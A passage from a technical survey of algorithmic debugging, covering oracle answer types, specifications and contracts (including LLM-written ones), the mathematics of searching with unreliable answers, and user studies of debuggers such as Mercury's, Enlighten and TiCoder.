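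In 1986, Pereira proposed the term "inadmissible" for calls that should never have happened. Naish, in *Three-valued declarative debugging*, illustrates the idea with `merge`, a routine that combines two sorted lists into one. If `merge` turns [2,3] and [1,2] into [2,1,2,3], it is at fault, because both inputs were sorted and the output is not. If it turns [2,3] and [2,1] into the same list, the fault is elsewhere, because the second input was already unsorted.

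Answering "no" to the second call would send the search into `merge`, which behaved correctly. After "inadmissible", the next question can be where [2,1] came from. If a sorting routine returned it, that result is wrong and the search continues there. If none of the other results is wrong, the bug is in the routine that called `merge` with an unsorted list. Naish defines this as a second kind of buggy node, one with a wrong result, no children with wrong results, and at least one inadmissible child.

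Answering yes would also have steered the search away from `merge`, and Naish, in *Missing answers and negation*, accepts that this works within a single session about a wrong answer. But if the tool stores the yes, it can cause trouble later. Suppose someone rewrites `merge` so that the same call returns [2,2,1,3]. `merge` no longer gives the result that the oracle called right, so the tool may identify it as the cause of a missing answer, even though no programmer cares what it does with unsorted lists. This is a particular risk with LLM-written code, because a model can rewrite a helper many times between sessions.

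Researchers were slow to adopt Pereira's proposal. According to *Declarative Diagnosis of Missing Answers*, many kept using Shapiro's algorithms, which were simpler and more clearly presented.

Answering "don't know" can make the result less precise. If the shop's owner gives this answer about `clean`, the tool has no other call to ask about and can conclude only that the fault is in `clean` or `delivery`. In a larger tree, the answers about other calls often make the skipped question irrelevant. Freja, a debugger for the functional language Haskell, also accepted "maybe yes" and "maybe no". These guide the search as definite answers do, but the tool can return to them if it finds no bug.

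"Trusted" is meant for code the user has good reason to believe is correct, such as a standard library. Its meaning varies. In Caballero and colleagues' description, the tool marks every call to a trusted routine as right, which would normally discard everything beneath those calls too. In Mercury's *Commands*, trusting a routine clears only its own code, and the routines it calls remain suspect.

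The difference matters when trusted code calls untrusted code. For example, Python's `sorted` can order items using a routine supplied by the caller, such as `price_with_tax`. If `price_with_tax` is faulty, `sorted` returns the items in the wrong order even though `sorted` itself has no bug. A tool that marked the call to `sorted` as right would exclude the fault from its search, while Mercury's debugger could still ask the user about `price_with_tax`. Maclarty, whose thesis describes that debugger, warns that trusting routines is "trickier than it seems" in programs that pass routines to one another.

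Trust can also conflict with the assumption that there is a symptom. Maclarty's bug report *declarative debugger going up search tree when initial node trusted* describes what happened when a user started the debugger on a trusted call whose children were all trusted as well. The debugger ruled out a wrong result because the code was trusted, and a right result because nobody would start a debugger on a right result. It therefore treated the call as inadmissible and began searching the routines above it. An auditor might well start on a right result, and the debugger would then search for the source of an error that had never occurred.

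Caballero and colleagues suggest trusting code that someone has proved correct or that has not changed. When a model writes a whole program at once, this rule leaves little to trust except the libraries the program uses.

### Documents, tests and older versions as the oracle

If nobody remembers deciding what a routine should do, the oracle may rely on a written description instead. Many routines begin with a docstring, a short note on their purpose. Suppose the docstring in `discount` reads "Return 10% of the amount if a member's order exceeds 100, otherwise 0." An oracle who relies on it will accept `discount(100, member) = 0`. The results of `subtotal` and `add_tax` are right too, so the tool will report a bug in `invoice`, even though its code is correct.

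The value of a docstring therefore depends on where it came from. If the model wrote this one by summarising the finished code, it repeated the fault in English. If it had written the docstring from the shop's request, before writing the code, the docstring would more likely contain "100 or more", and the oracle would reject the 0.

A contract states the same kind of information more exactly. Its precondition describes which inputs a routine accepts and can identify inadmissible calls, while its postcondition describes what the result must be like and can identify wrong results. If both are written as code, the tool can run them to answer the questions it generates.

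Language models make mistakes in contracts too. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for generating code together with its specification, includes a precondition in which a model required a number k to be less than the count of distinct elements in a list, when it should have allowed k to equal that count. The invoice has the same kind of mistake, a wrongly excluded boundary value. A debugger that relied on this precondition would reject a legitimate call as inadmissible and look for the fault outside that call.

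A debugger can use unit tests to answer questions about the exact calls they cover. Of the 14 debuggers that Caballero and colleagues compared in 2017, only EDD, the debugger for Erlang, could do this. But if a program passes all its unit tests, these answers can only be "yes", because a "no" would require a failing test. And if a language model wrote the tests, the expected results may be wrong.

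A debugger can get far more answers from an older version of the program. Two of the other debuggers could run the old routine, from a version the user trusted, on the recorded inputs and compare the results. For a translation such as Bun's, the old version can also provide the symptom to start from, since any input on which the two programs differ will do. If the old program behaves as the user wants, nobody has to know what each routine is meant to do.

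The two programs must still divide the work in a similar way. If the translation contains a helper with no counterpart in the original, the auditor cannot check it by comparison, and the search has to stop at the nearest routine that does have a counterpart. Comparison will also miss any fault carried over from the original and flag every deliberate improvement as an error.

### From a request to a specification

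Most new programs have no older version to compare against, so someone has to turn the user's request into a specification a computer can check. This has become more attractive now that language models can write formal proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because a small, reliable program can reject any invalid proof. But the proof shows only that the code meets the specification, which may differ greatly from what the user wanted.

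*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny routine can have postconditions, and the verifier checks that the code always meets them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of 164 small tasks ten times, using another team's method for writing verified programs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

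Those numbers show that "verified" can mean very little. A debugger looking for contracts in these programs would have found none in about 19 out of 20. This isn't evidence that Claude writes poor specifications, because the example in the prompt had no postcondition to imitate.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each routine to have at least one postcondition that refers to a definition in the specification. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 14.82% on another. They illustrate how this can happen with a routine that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition requires only a result of at least 0. The verifier accepts the routine even though it returns 0 for [5,3,7], and an oracle that relied on the postcondition would accept that result too.

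Trying a weak postcondition on examples can expose it. A check called Post2Exe turns the postcondition into runnable code and tests whether it accepts results known to be right and rejects results known to be wrong. The shop's owner could supply such examples for the invoice without knowing anything about the code: a member's order of 100 should cost 108, and 120 is wrong. The owner would find it harder to supply examples for `clean`.

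*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for the formal-verification company Runtime Verification, collects similar failures. In one study, specifications that language models wrote for Rust programs left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Language models that judged those specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

In another case, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude's answer was essentially the textbook version of the protocol, from the appendix of the paper that introduced it, and had little to do with Etcd's actual code. It was a poor description of Etcd, but a description that does not come from the code has some value for an audit because it cannot contain mistakes copied from the code. An auditor who relied on it would still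 wrongly reject every place where Etcd's programmers departed from the textbook on purpose.

Some intentions apply to almost every program, such as not crashing and not using memory it has no right to use, so nobody has to work them out from a request. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make these test programs fail. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, too many for a person to read, but a proof checker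 can check them.

This approach needs no symptom, because a proof covers all inputs instead of a single run. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the guarantee covers only 239 starting points in the libraries and holds only within a model of the computer and operating system. The guarantee also concerns only crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, so the invoice program could pass such a check and still charge 120 instead of 108.

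In one case Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common format for compressed data, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's public specification. The specification provided a way to check whether the output was right, but it doesn't define what each helper routine in the kernel should return.

A prover may have to fill in those details, since a proof about a large program is usually done in parts and needs a statement of what each part guarantees. If a bug makes the proof fail, an algorithmic debugger could use the statements written so far as the helpers' intended behaviour and answer its questions from them. The statements would be the prover's own decisions about what the helpers should do, but unlike a docstring that summarises the code, they would be written to fit the specification of the whole program.

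## What wrong answers do: calculations and simulated users

A session is guaranteed to end at a buggy node only if every answer is right. An oracle can accept a wrong result (a false yes) or reject a right one (a false no), and either mistake can make the tool report a correct routine as buggy.

### One wrong answer

The oracle that relied on the mistaken docstring wrongly accepted `discount(100, member) = 0`. `invoice` then had three children, all accepted, so the tool reported `invoice` as the buggy function.

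The oracle could easily reject the result of `add_tax` by mistake, because 120 is the figure the customer complained about. `add_tax` called nothing, so the session would then end by reporting a bug in a line that correctly multiplies by 1.20. If `add_tax` had called other routines, correct answers about those calls would have ruled them out, and the debugger would still have reported `add_tax` as the bug.

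Briefly reading the blamed routine exposes many such mistakes. `invoice` has three lines and `add_tax` has one, and neither contains anything to fix. The reading doesn't show where the fault is, but it narrows down which answer was wrong. If the blamed routine is correct, either its own result was right or the oracle wrongly accepted one of its children. The result of `invoice` is the symptom, so the mistake must be among the three yeses. In a tree whose root has 999 children, there would be 999 yeses to check.

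Much of the search may remain even after someone identifies which answer was wrong. In Silva's example with 27 nodes, the fault is in `sum2`. A mistaken yes about `comput3` makes the tool report the fault in `computs`, the routine that called it. A reader can check that `computs` is correct, look again at its three children and see that the result of `comput3` was wrong. But `sum2` is two calls below `comput3`, so the tool has to resume its search among the nine nodes it had discarded.

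Trusting the verdict can make matters worse. A programmer or a language model told to repair `invoice` could add a line that subtracts 10 when a member's order comes to exactly 100. The bill would then correctly come to 108, but `discount` would still give the wrong result to any other routine that called it.

### How errors add up over a session

If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all q answers are right with probability p^q. When a run has only one buggy node, almost any wrong answer makes the debugger miss it, so p^q is roughly the chance that the session finds the buggy node.

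| Accuracy of one answer | 10 answers all right | 10 majorities of three all right | 59 answers all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | over 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.002 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.000002 |

Ten questions were enough for the chain of 1,000 nested calls, and the run of the Javassist library took about 59. An oracle needs to be right about 99% of the time to have a 90% chance of answering all ten questions correctly.

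Errors in reading do not compound this way, because a reader who misjudges one routine can still judge the others correctly. But a reader who is right about 90% of routines will wrongly suspect about 100 of every 1,000 correct ones.

One remedy is to ask each question three times and take the majority answer. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, at least two of the three are right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. For ten questions, this raises the probability of getting every one right from 0.35 to 0.75, but the session takes 30 answers instead of ten.

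This calculation assumes that the three answers are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one language model. A model that wrongly treats the discount as starting above 100 will probably accept the 0 every time. Suppose that half of a model's 10% error rate comes from consistent mistakes like this one and the other half from chance. A majority of three then raises its accuracy only to about 94%, and the chance of ten right answers to 0.55. Repeating the questions more often could not raise that chance above 0.60.

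*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a general formula for this loss. If the errors in N answers have an average correlation of ρ, the answers are worth only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, three answers are worth 1.9 and eight are worth 2.6. Asking a model the same question again can even add nothing. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on legal documents, Gemini-3.5-Flash answered 30 questions twelve times each and gave the same answer to a question every time.

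Voting helps when a model's mistakes vary. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Wrong answers to a maths problem are easy to outvote because they often differ from one another, but all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. Asking three different models may not help much either, since models share many errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best majority of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

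### Searching with unreliable answers

Repeating every question is also wasteful. Mathematicians have studied better ways to search with unreliable answers since 1961, when Alfréd Rényi described a guessing game in which some of the answers are wrong. Stanisław Ulam later proposed a similar game, and *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) surveys these games, now called Rényi–Ulam games. One of Rényi's examples is close to debugging. A complex mechanism has one faulty component, and tests of whether a given group of components contains it sometimes give the wrong result.

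Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once or twice. Without lies it takes 20. Asking each question twice, and a third time when the answers disagree, would find the number despite one lie in at most 41 questions. According to Pelc, the best strategy needs 25 for one lie, 29 for two and 33 for three.

A counting argument shows why at least 25 questions are needed when one answer may be a lie. With q questions, each number can produce q + 1 different series of answers, one without a lie and q with a lie in one position. No two numbers can share a series, and there are only 2^q series, so 1,000,000 × (q + 1) can be at most 2^q. This rules out 24 questions, since 25 million is more than 16.8 million, but not 25, since 26 million is less than 33.6 million. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*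 (2007) gives a short proof that a strategy with 25 questions exists.

The tolerable error rate depends on how the errors arise. If an opponent can choose which answers are wrong, no strategy is guaranteed to succeed once a third of the answers can be wrong. If each answer is wrong at random, independently of the others, a good strategy can tolerate any error rate below one half.

Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal (2015), in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs*, extended the random case to trees and other networks. In their version, the searcher names a node and learns either that the target is there or which neighbour is the next step towards it. If every answer is right, log₂ n questions are enough for n nodes. If each is right with probability p, the expected number is roughly

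log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how uncertain each answer is. At 90% accuracy, the formula gives 1.9 times as many questions as error-free answers would require, or about 19 instead of 10 for 1,000 nodes, and at 80% it gives 3.6 times as many. The full bound has further terms that grow more slowly with n and depend on how sure the searcher wants to be.

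The method works because no single answer rules a node out. Every node has a weight representing how likely it is to be the target. After each answer, the searcher multiplies the weights of the nodes that fit the answer by p and the others by 1 − p. The searcher then asks about a node near the middle of the remaining weight.

The same rule would have corrected the invoice session. Suppose exactly one of the four routines is faulty, all four are equally suspect at first, and the oracle is right 90% of the time. The oracle accepts all three children of `invoice`, but is wrong about `discount`.

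| Suspect | At the start | After three yeses | After a reader clears `invoice` | After a no about `discount` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice` | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| `subtotal` | 25% | 8% | 33% | 9% |
| `discount` | 25% | 8% | 33% | 82% |
| `add_tax` | 25% | 8% | 33% | 9% |

After the reader marks `invoice` as correct, this debugger still has three candidates for the bug, whereas an ordinary one would have none. It recovers as soon as the oracle answers correctly about `discount`.

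The formula does not apply directly to every execution tree, because it assumes answers that contain more information than a yes or no. If an oracle rejects a call that made 100 others, its answer does not show which of the 100 to check next. In a chain of nested calls, each call makes only one other, so a yes or no is enough. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues also analyse questions that only divide a tree into two parts, as those of algorithmic debugging do, but they assume that every answer is right. Pelc allows for one wrong answer, on trees in which each node has two children. Asking only whether the target is in a given subtree then takes more questions than asking about any set of nodes, but the ratio between the two numbers of questions approaches 1 as the tree grows.

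The recovery in the table also depends on the second answer differing from the first. Pelc discusses a game that forbids repeated questions, because a permanent fault in a test would produce the same error again. With one lie and more than three possibilities, this rule does not increase the number of questions needed, because questions about different, overlapping sets can expose the lie. A debugger has fewer ways to do this, since it can ask only about the calls in its tree.

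*Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh, 2016) shows that a search can become much harder when asking again always brings the same answer. Each node holds a fixed pointer to one of its neighbours. Most point towards the target, but with probability q a node is faulty and its pointer is random. If the target is one of n neighbours of a central node, the average number of queries needed grows in proportion to n, whereas it would stay constant if the searcher could get fresh advice.

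For trees in general, they found a threshold at an error rate of about 1/√Δ, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours any node has. An efficient search is possible below this threshold, but above it the number of queries can grow exponentially with the depth of the target. If nodes have up to 100 neighbours, the threshold is around 10%. The exact figure would be different for yes-or-no questions, but wide trees are the difficult case, as they were when every answer was right.

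Even this model treats errors at different nodes as independent. But an oracle that is wrong about the discount would probably misjudge every call that depends on it.

### Debuggers that allow for mistakes

*Debugging with Intelligence via Probabilistic Inference* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a probabilistic debugger for Python. The debugger gives each input a 95% chance of being right, the symptom a 5% chance and every other value 50%. It then adjusts these figures using rules about how the program's steps depend on one another. If the values that went into a step are probably right and the value that came out is probably wrong, the step is probably faulty. This rule applies the definition of a buggy node to single statements, using probabilities.

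The tool also uses weaker clues, such as whether a routine's name resembles that of the variable with the wrong value. One of their examples is a program that prepares web addresses, where a space should be written as `%20`. The program encodes an address that is already encoded, so `%20` becomes `%2520`. From the single failing run, the tool gave the faulty statement an 11% chance of being correct, the lowest of any statement, and so identified it before the user had answered any questions.

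Xu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier debugger that traces wrong values back through the program and treats every answer as final. In the same example, a user who picked the wrong one of two joined pieces of text would send that debugger down a path that never reaches the fault. In their own tool, other evidence can outweigh the mistake, though this takes a few more rounds. They argue this from the tool's design and did not test it with wrong answers. When some of the researchers answered the questions themselves, the tool took an average of three steps on 25 bugs from Python projects and five on ten small programs.

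Two related Java debuggers show more directly the change from treating answers as final to letting them be adjusted. Li, d'Amorim and Orso described the earlier one, Swift, in *Iterative User-Driven Fault Localization*. Swift uses test results to decide which call to ask about, then narrows the search after each answer much as an ordinary algorithmic debugger does. With simulated answers, it needed fewer than ten questions per fault on average across 26 faults, but it assumes that the developer's answers are correct.

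### Enlighten and its simulated users

Enlighten, the successor to Swift, treats a yes as evidence instead of proof. In *Enlightened Debugging* (2018), Li, Zhu and colleagues explain that it needs a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It begins by giving every statement a score for how suspicious it is:

score = f / √((f + p)(f + m))

Here f is the number of failing tests that ran the statement, and m is the number that did not. The term p counts the passing tests that ran it, with a weight of 0.1 each. A statement that runs in every failing test and no passing test gets the highest score, 1.

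Their example is a stack, a list from which a program removes the most recently added item first. The routine `pop` removes an item without checking that there is one, so calling it on an empty stack changes the item count from 0 to −1. The failing test adds an item, empties the stack with `clear`, calls `pop`, and then crashes in `peek`, which reads the top item.

`clear` runs only in the failing test, so its code scores 1. The code of `pop` also runs in one passing test, so it scores 1/√1.1, or 0.95. Enlighten therefore asks about `clear` first. The developer sees that it correctly set the number of items to 0 and accepts the result. An ordinary algorithmic debugger would then discard that call. Enlighten instead adds an imaginary passing test with a weight of 1, ten times that of a real one, which lowers the score of `clear` to 1/√2, or 0.71. Enlighten could therefore ask about the call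 again if the developer had accepted it by mistake.

Enlighten's next question is about `peek`, and the developer replies that its input, −1, was already wrong, which is much like answering "inadmissible". To choose the next call, the tool scores the values that each call returned or changed. A value's score is the highest score among the statements that produced it, multiplied by one plus the number of known wrong values that depend on it. The crash and the −1 both depend on the value from `pop`, so that value now scores 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, the highest in the run. The third question is about `pop`, and the developer finds the fault.

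Each question is about a single value, which is easier to judge than everything a call returned and changed. When the developer rejects a value that a call produced, Enlighten also asks whether the fault is in that routine's own code, so the session includes the short reading that exposes many mistakes.

Li and colleagues tested Enlighten with a simulated user before trying it with people. They used three open-source Java libraries with 27 real faults and 1,780 seeded ones, which a program had created by making small changes to correct code. They left out faults that the initial scores already ranked at the top. To answer a question, the simulated user ran the same call on the corrected code and compared the results.

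When the simulated user answered every question correctly, Enlighten located 26 of the 27 real faults, asking 4.81 questions on average. The median was 2, but two difficult faults raised the average by taking 51 of the 125 questions. The real fault it missed produced partly wrong text, and the simulated user, which judged one character at a time, kept checking a character that was right. Enlighten located 80% of the seeded faults with a single question and missed 1% of them.

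Li and colleagues then made the simulated user accept some wrong values at random.

| Chance of a false yes | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra questions | 6.13% | 13.89% | 21.24% | 28.58% | 35.75% | 42.67% |

Even when 30% of the answers were wrong, Enlighten located over 99.8% of the faults. That figure presumably excludes the faults it missed when every answer was right, since these alone were about 1%. For comparison, a top-down session on Silva's 27-node example needs five correct "no" answers. If each had a 30% chance of becoming a "yes", all five would be right only 17% of the time. Divide and query needs two "no" answers, and both would be right 49% of the time.

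The simulation is good evidence that a debugger can tolerate random false yeses, but it did not include false noes, which Li and colleagues considered less likely and left for later work. Enlighten tolerates false noes much less well because, after a no, it still limits its search to the statements that ran during the rejected call, as Swift did. A false no about `add_tax` would therefore remove `discount` from the search.

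Random errors are also the easiest kind to overcome. A user who is wrong 30% of the time, at random, needs an average of 1/0.7 = 1.43 attempts to give a right answer, 43% more than a user who is always right. This is almost exactly the increase in the simulation, and the same calculation also gives close to the simulated figures for lower error rates. Each wrong answer may therefore have added little more than another attempt. Another attempt would not help if a language model made the same mistake every time, though Enlighten might still reach the fault through questions about other calls.

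The simulated user had two further advantages over a real one. It could get the correct result of every routine by running the corrected program, which an auditor of new code does not have. The simulation also ended a session when Enlighten's most suspicious value came from the faulty statement, in the call the user was being asked about. A real user would not know that this had happened, and one who had just accepted the faulty call's result would have no reason to stop there.

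## People answering the questions: tools in use and controlled experiments

Real users misread questions, get tired of them and sometimes give up on the tool. Few programmers have used an algorithmic debugger. But in controlled experiments, people did better when a tool asked them about results than when they worked without it.

### Fourteen debuggers and few users

In 2017 Caballero and colleagues compared 14 algorithmic debuggers, the oldest from 1987. Nine were for NU-Prolog, Haskell, Curry, Toy, Mercury or Maude, languages with few users outside universities. The first to support all of Java, DDJ, appeared in 2009. Two later Java debuggers ran inside Eclipse, an editor many Java programmers use.

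Many of these tools did not outlast the research that produced them. *State of the Practice in Algorithmic Debugging*, which compares nine debuggers in versions up to 2008, reports that researchers generally maintained them as part of a thesis or university project, and that no commercial algorithmic debugger was known. When Caballero and colleagues made their comparison, the latest version of Freja was from 2000 and the latest version of Buddha was from 2006. They concluded that almost no working programmer had heard of algorithmic debugging.

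Caballero and colleagues give scale as the main reason researchers abandoned so many algorithmic debuggers. A tree that records the inputs and result of every call can take up gigabytes, and debuggers that kept all of it in main memory crashed on programs of realistic size. Later tools kept the tree on disk or built only the parts they needed, and by 2017 Caballero and colleagues considered the problem solved.

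The time a person spends answering is harder to reduce. Caballero and colleagues estimate the length of a session as

T = G + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where G is the time needed to build the tree, n is the number of questions and dᵢ is the time it takes to answer question i. Most navigation strategies aim to make n smaller, but halving the number of questions saves nothing if each one then takes twice as long. The formula also leaves out the time spent reading the blamed routine and recovering from wrong answers.

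Users complained about the number and difficulty of the questions, and about having too little control over the search. In many tools, a programmer who already suspected one routine could not direct the search there and had to answer questions about others first. Users also wanted the debuggers to work with their other tools and to locate faults within a routine, not just identify the faulty routine.

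Caballero and colleagues give an example of a difficult question from Mercury's debugger. It was more than 1,400 lines long and came up while someone was debugging a compiler.

### Four bugs in Mercury programs

MacLarty (2005) prints the first few lines of such a question in *Practical Declarative Debugging of Mercury Programs*, the thesis that describes the debugger, and notes that 1,875 more followed. The thesis also reports how the debugger found four real bugs, two in the Mercury compiler, which has over 300,000 lines of code, and two in the debugger itself, which has about 10,000.

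The long question concerned a bug that made the compiler crash on a test program with a certain optimisation switched on. The optimisation did not apply to that program, so it should have left the program unchanged. The debugger displayed the program's internal representation before and after the optimisation and asked whether the result was right. MacLarty saved the two versions to files and used a standard tool to list the differences, rather than trying to read everything. A value recorded as 42 in the first version had become "free", meaning not yet set, in the second.

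Mercury's debugger lets the user mark the wrong part of a result and then jumps to the call that produced it. MacLarty marked the whole table of variables that contained the wrong value, and the next question was only 13 lines long. The third and last question was about a routine that had kept the wrong entry when merging two tables.

The debugger identified this routine as the source of the bug because it called only library code, which the debugger trusted. The questions had narrowed the search to the right place, but the mistake was in the library. MacLarty read the library routine that did the merging and found an obvious copy-and-paste error.

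For comparison, MacLarty repeated the session with divide and query. This session took seven questions, and all but the last were over 100 lines long. The second was 184 lines long, and MacLarty thought it would be almost impossible for someone unfamiliar with the code to answer. MacLarty could answer it only because the first session had already revealed the bug.

| Bug | Events to search | Strategy | Questions |
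|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler: optimisation | 3,896 | Marking the wrong part | 3 |
| | | Divide and query | 7 |
| Compiler: termination analyser | not stated | Upward from the crash | 25 |
| Debugger: first bug | 893 | Divide and query | 11 |
| | | Top-down | 12 |
| Debugger: second bug | 166 | Divide and query | 8 |
| | | Top-down | 5 |

The session with 25 questions took about an hour. The user, a colleague of MacLarty's, answered yes twelve times, no five times and "inadmissible" three times, and skipped five that looked too complicated. No question took more than a few minutes. The routine the debugger blamed contained only part of the bug, but from there the user quickly found the rest.

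Building the tree could also be slow. A run of the compiler on a larger file produced more than 200 million events, and the debugger took about ten minutes to build enough of the tree to reach a bug at the bottom. It ran the program seven times, recording a different part each time. MacLarty considered ten minutes acceptable because the user would probably spend much longer answering its questions.

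MacLarty concluded that making questions easier matters more than asking fewer of them. The formula gives the same total for one two-hour question as for 120 one-minute questions. But someone interrupted during the two-hour question has to recall everything worked out so far, while someone answering the one-minute questions loses a minute at most.

The order of the questions matters for the same reason. Divide and query jumps between unrelated parts of the program, which MacLarty found very confusing in unfamiliar code. Top-down questions follow the order in which the program ran, so what the user learned from one often helps with the next. Someone auditing code that a language model wrote is nearly always unfamiliar with it, so they might do better with the top-down strategy even though it takes more questions.

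MacLarty's experience with the optimisation bug is encouraging for such an auditor, because he answered the questions without knowing that part of the compiler. He relied on the routines' names, the comments in the code and the knowledge that the optimisation should have changed nothing. But names and comments are less reliable evidence when the model that wrote the code also wrote them.

These are case studies by the person who built most of the debugger's new features, and nobody tried to find the same bugs by reading. MacLarty remarks, without having tested it, that critical reading often reveals the bug in a small program but becomes impractical in a large one.

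### What low adoption can show

Most programmers never had the chance to try algorithmic debugging. For decades, there was no such debugger for the language they used, or it ran out of memory on programs like theirs. Its lack of use is therefore weak evidence about whether answering questions finds more faults than reading code. If programmers had tried it and gone back to their old methods, that would be evidence against it.

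The lack of industrial adoption is stronger evidence about the method's convenience than about its accuracy. Caballero and colleagues list complaints about effort and control, not about debuggers identifying the wrong code as faulty. After 35 years, some of them with working tools for Java, they still saw no move into industry. A method that saved programmers a great deal of time with little effort would probably have spread further, even from a university prototype.

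The people who did not adopt it were also mostly debugging programs that they or their colleagues had written. They often had a good idea where to look, so a fixed series of questions slowed them down. An auditor of LLM-written code has fewer such hunches and so loses less by following the questions.

### Enlighten with 24 students

Li and colleagues also compared Enlighten, their question-asking debugger, with ordinary debugging. The participants were 24 graduate students from Georgia Tech and the Federal University of Pernambuco, all with at least three years of programming experience.

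The four faults came from released versions of Java libraries. Twelve students worked on the two easier faults, and the other twelve worked on the two harder ones. Each student used Enlighten for one fault and any method they liked for the other, such as Eclipse's own debugger, extra print statements or stepping through the program. Half of each group used Enlighten for the first fault and half for the second.

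The table gives the number of students who located each fault and, for those who did, the average time in minutes.

| Fault | Own methods | Time | Enlighten | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying complex numbers | 6 of 6 | 13.9 | 6 of 6 | 7.5 |
| Computing a common divisor | 6 of 6 | 17.1 | 6 of 6 | 11.4 |
| Reading names in XML files | 4 of 6 | 24.4 | 6 of 6 | 9.3 |
| Building a full web address | 3 of 6 | 21.6 | 6 of 6 | 9.8 |

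Across the two easier faults, students averaged 9.4 minutes with Enlighten and 15.5 without it. For the two harder ones, all 12 students located the fault with Enlighten, in an average of 9.5 minutes. Only 7 of 12 did so without it, in an average of 23.2 minutes. That average excludes the five who failed, and counting each of them at the full 30 minutes allowed would raise it to 26.0.

The differences are large for such a small study, and Li and colleagues found them statistically significant. The easier faults had a 20-minute time limit, but three of the times for ordinary debugging exceed it. If Li and colleagues had enforced the limit, those three would have counted as failures, and Enlighten's advantage would have been larger.

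The students without Enlighten could have chosen to only read the code, so if they chose their methods sensibly, they should have done at least as well as people who were only allowed to read. The result therefore suggests that Enlighten would also beat reading alone on these faults, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from answering questions. Enlighten also colours suspicious values and shows the inputs and results of each call it selects. Students most often said it helped that the tool pointed them to the likely faulty call and showed the program's state in detail. Either could help someone who never answered a question. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a ranked list of suspicious statements gave no measurable advantage, so the ranking alone probably does not explain the result. They left a direct comparison for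 later work.

This was also not a test of algorithmic debugging in its original form, because Enlighten asks about single values rather than whole calls. Li and colleagues think having to judge a whole call at once makes the older tools error-prone and impractical for programs with a lot of stored data.

In trial runs, participants gave up because they did not understand some of the code. In the study itself, Li and colleagues therefore let all students ask what a routine was supposed to do, as they might ask a colleague who knew the program. This help matters most for an audit, because when a language model has written the program there may be nobody to ask.

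Students using Enlighten also kept reading the code. Several spent a long time studying the routine in a question, then found that they had not needed to. One found it difficult to think about data instead of code. Others wanted to see when a call happened in the run and which routines had led to it, because they found it hard to tell where an isolated call fit in.

### Programmers choosing between AI-written functions

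In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried out questions on people checking code from a language model. Fifteen programmers from Microsoft and universities each did three tasks. In each, they saw a description of a short Python function and had to say which of up to five candidates, if any, was correct. Four candidates were faulty functions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the correct one was the reference solution from the exercise collection that supplied the tasks.

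The researchers' system, TiCoder, asks the user about the results of tests before it shows any code. One task was to write a function that accepts a text only if it consists of two groups of lowercase letters joined by one underscore. TiCoder asked whether the function should return True for `Hello_world`. The right answer is no, because of the capital H. TiCoder then removed every candidate function whose result did not match the user's answer.

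Each programmer did one task without questions, one with two pass/fail questions like this, and one in which TiCoder showed only the input and the programmer had to supply the result. The researchers varied which task went with which version.

| | Candidates alone | Pass/fail questions | Supplying the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates shown | 5 | 3–4 if answers were right | 3–4 if answers were right |
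| Share of tasks done correctly | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The increase from 0.40 to 0.84 is statistically significant, but the increase to 0.64 and the differences in time are not. Programmers reported a significantly lower mental load with both kinds of question. Answering the questions does not seem to have increased their total time.

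Part of the improvement came from having fewer candidates to choose from. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time with five candidates, 25% with four and 33% with three. That increase alone is far too small to explain a rise of 44 percentage points. But the gain could be larger for someone who had narrowed the choice to two, if TiCoder had removed one of them.

The questions also helped people understand the task. One description asked for the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence", which confused several participants. Those without questions struggled to say what they did not understand until they had made up an example, while those with questions already had one to point to. An auditor might benefit in the same way, because judging particular results shows which parts of a request are vague.

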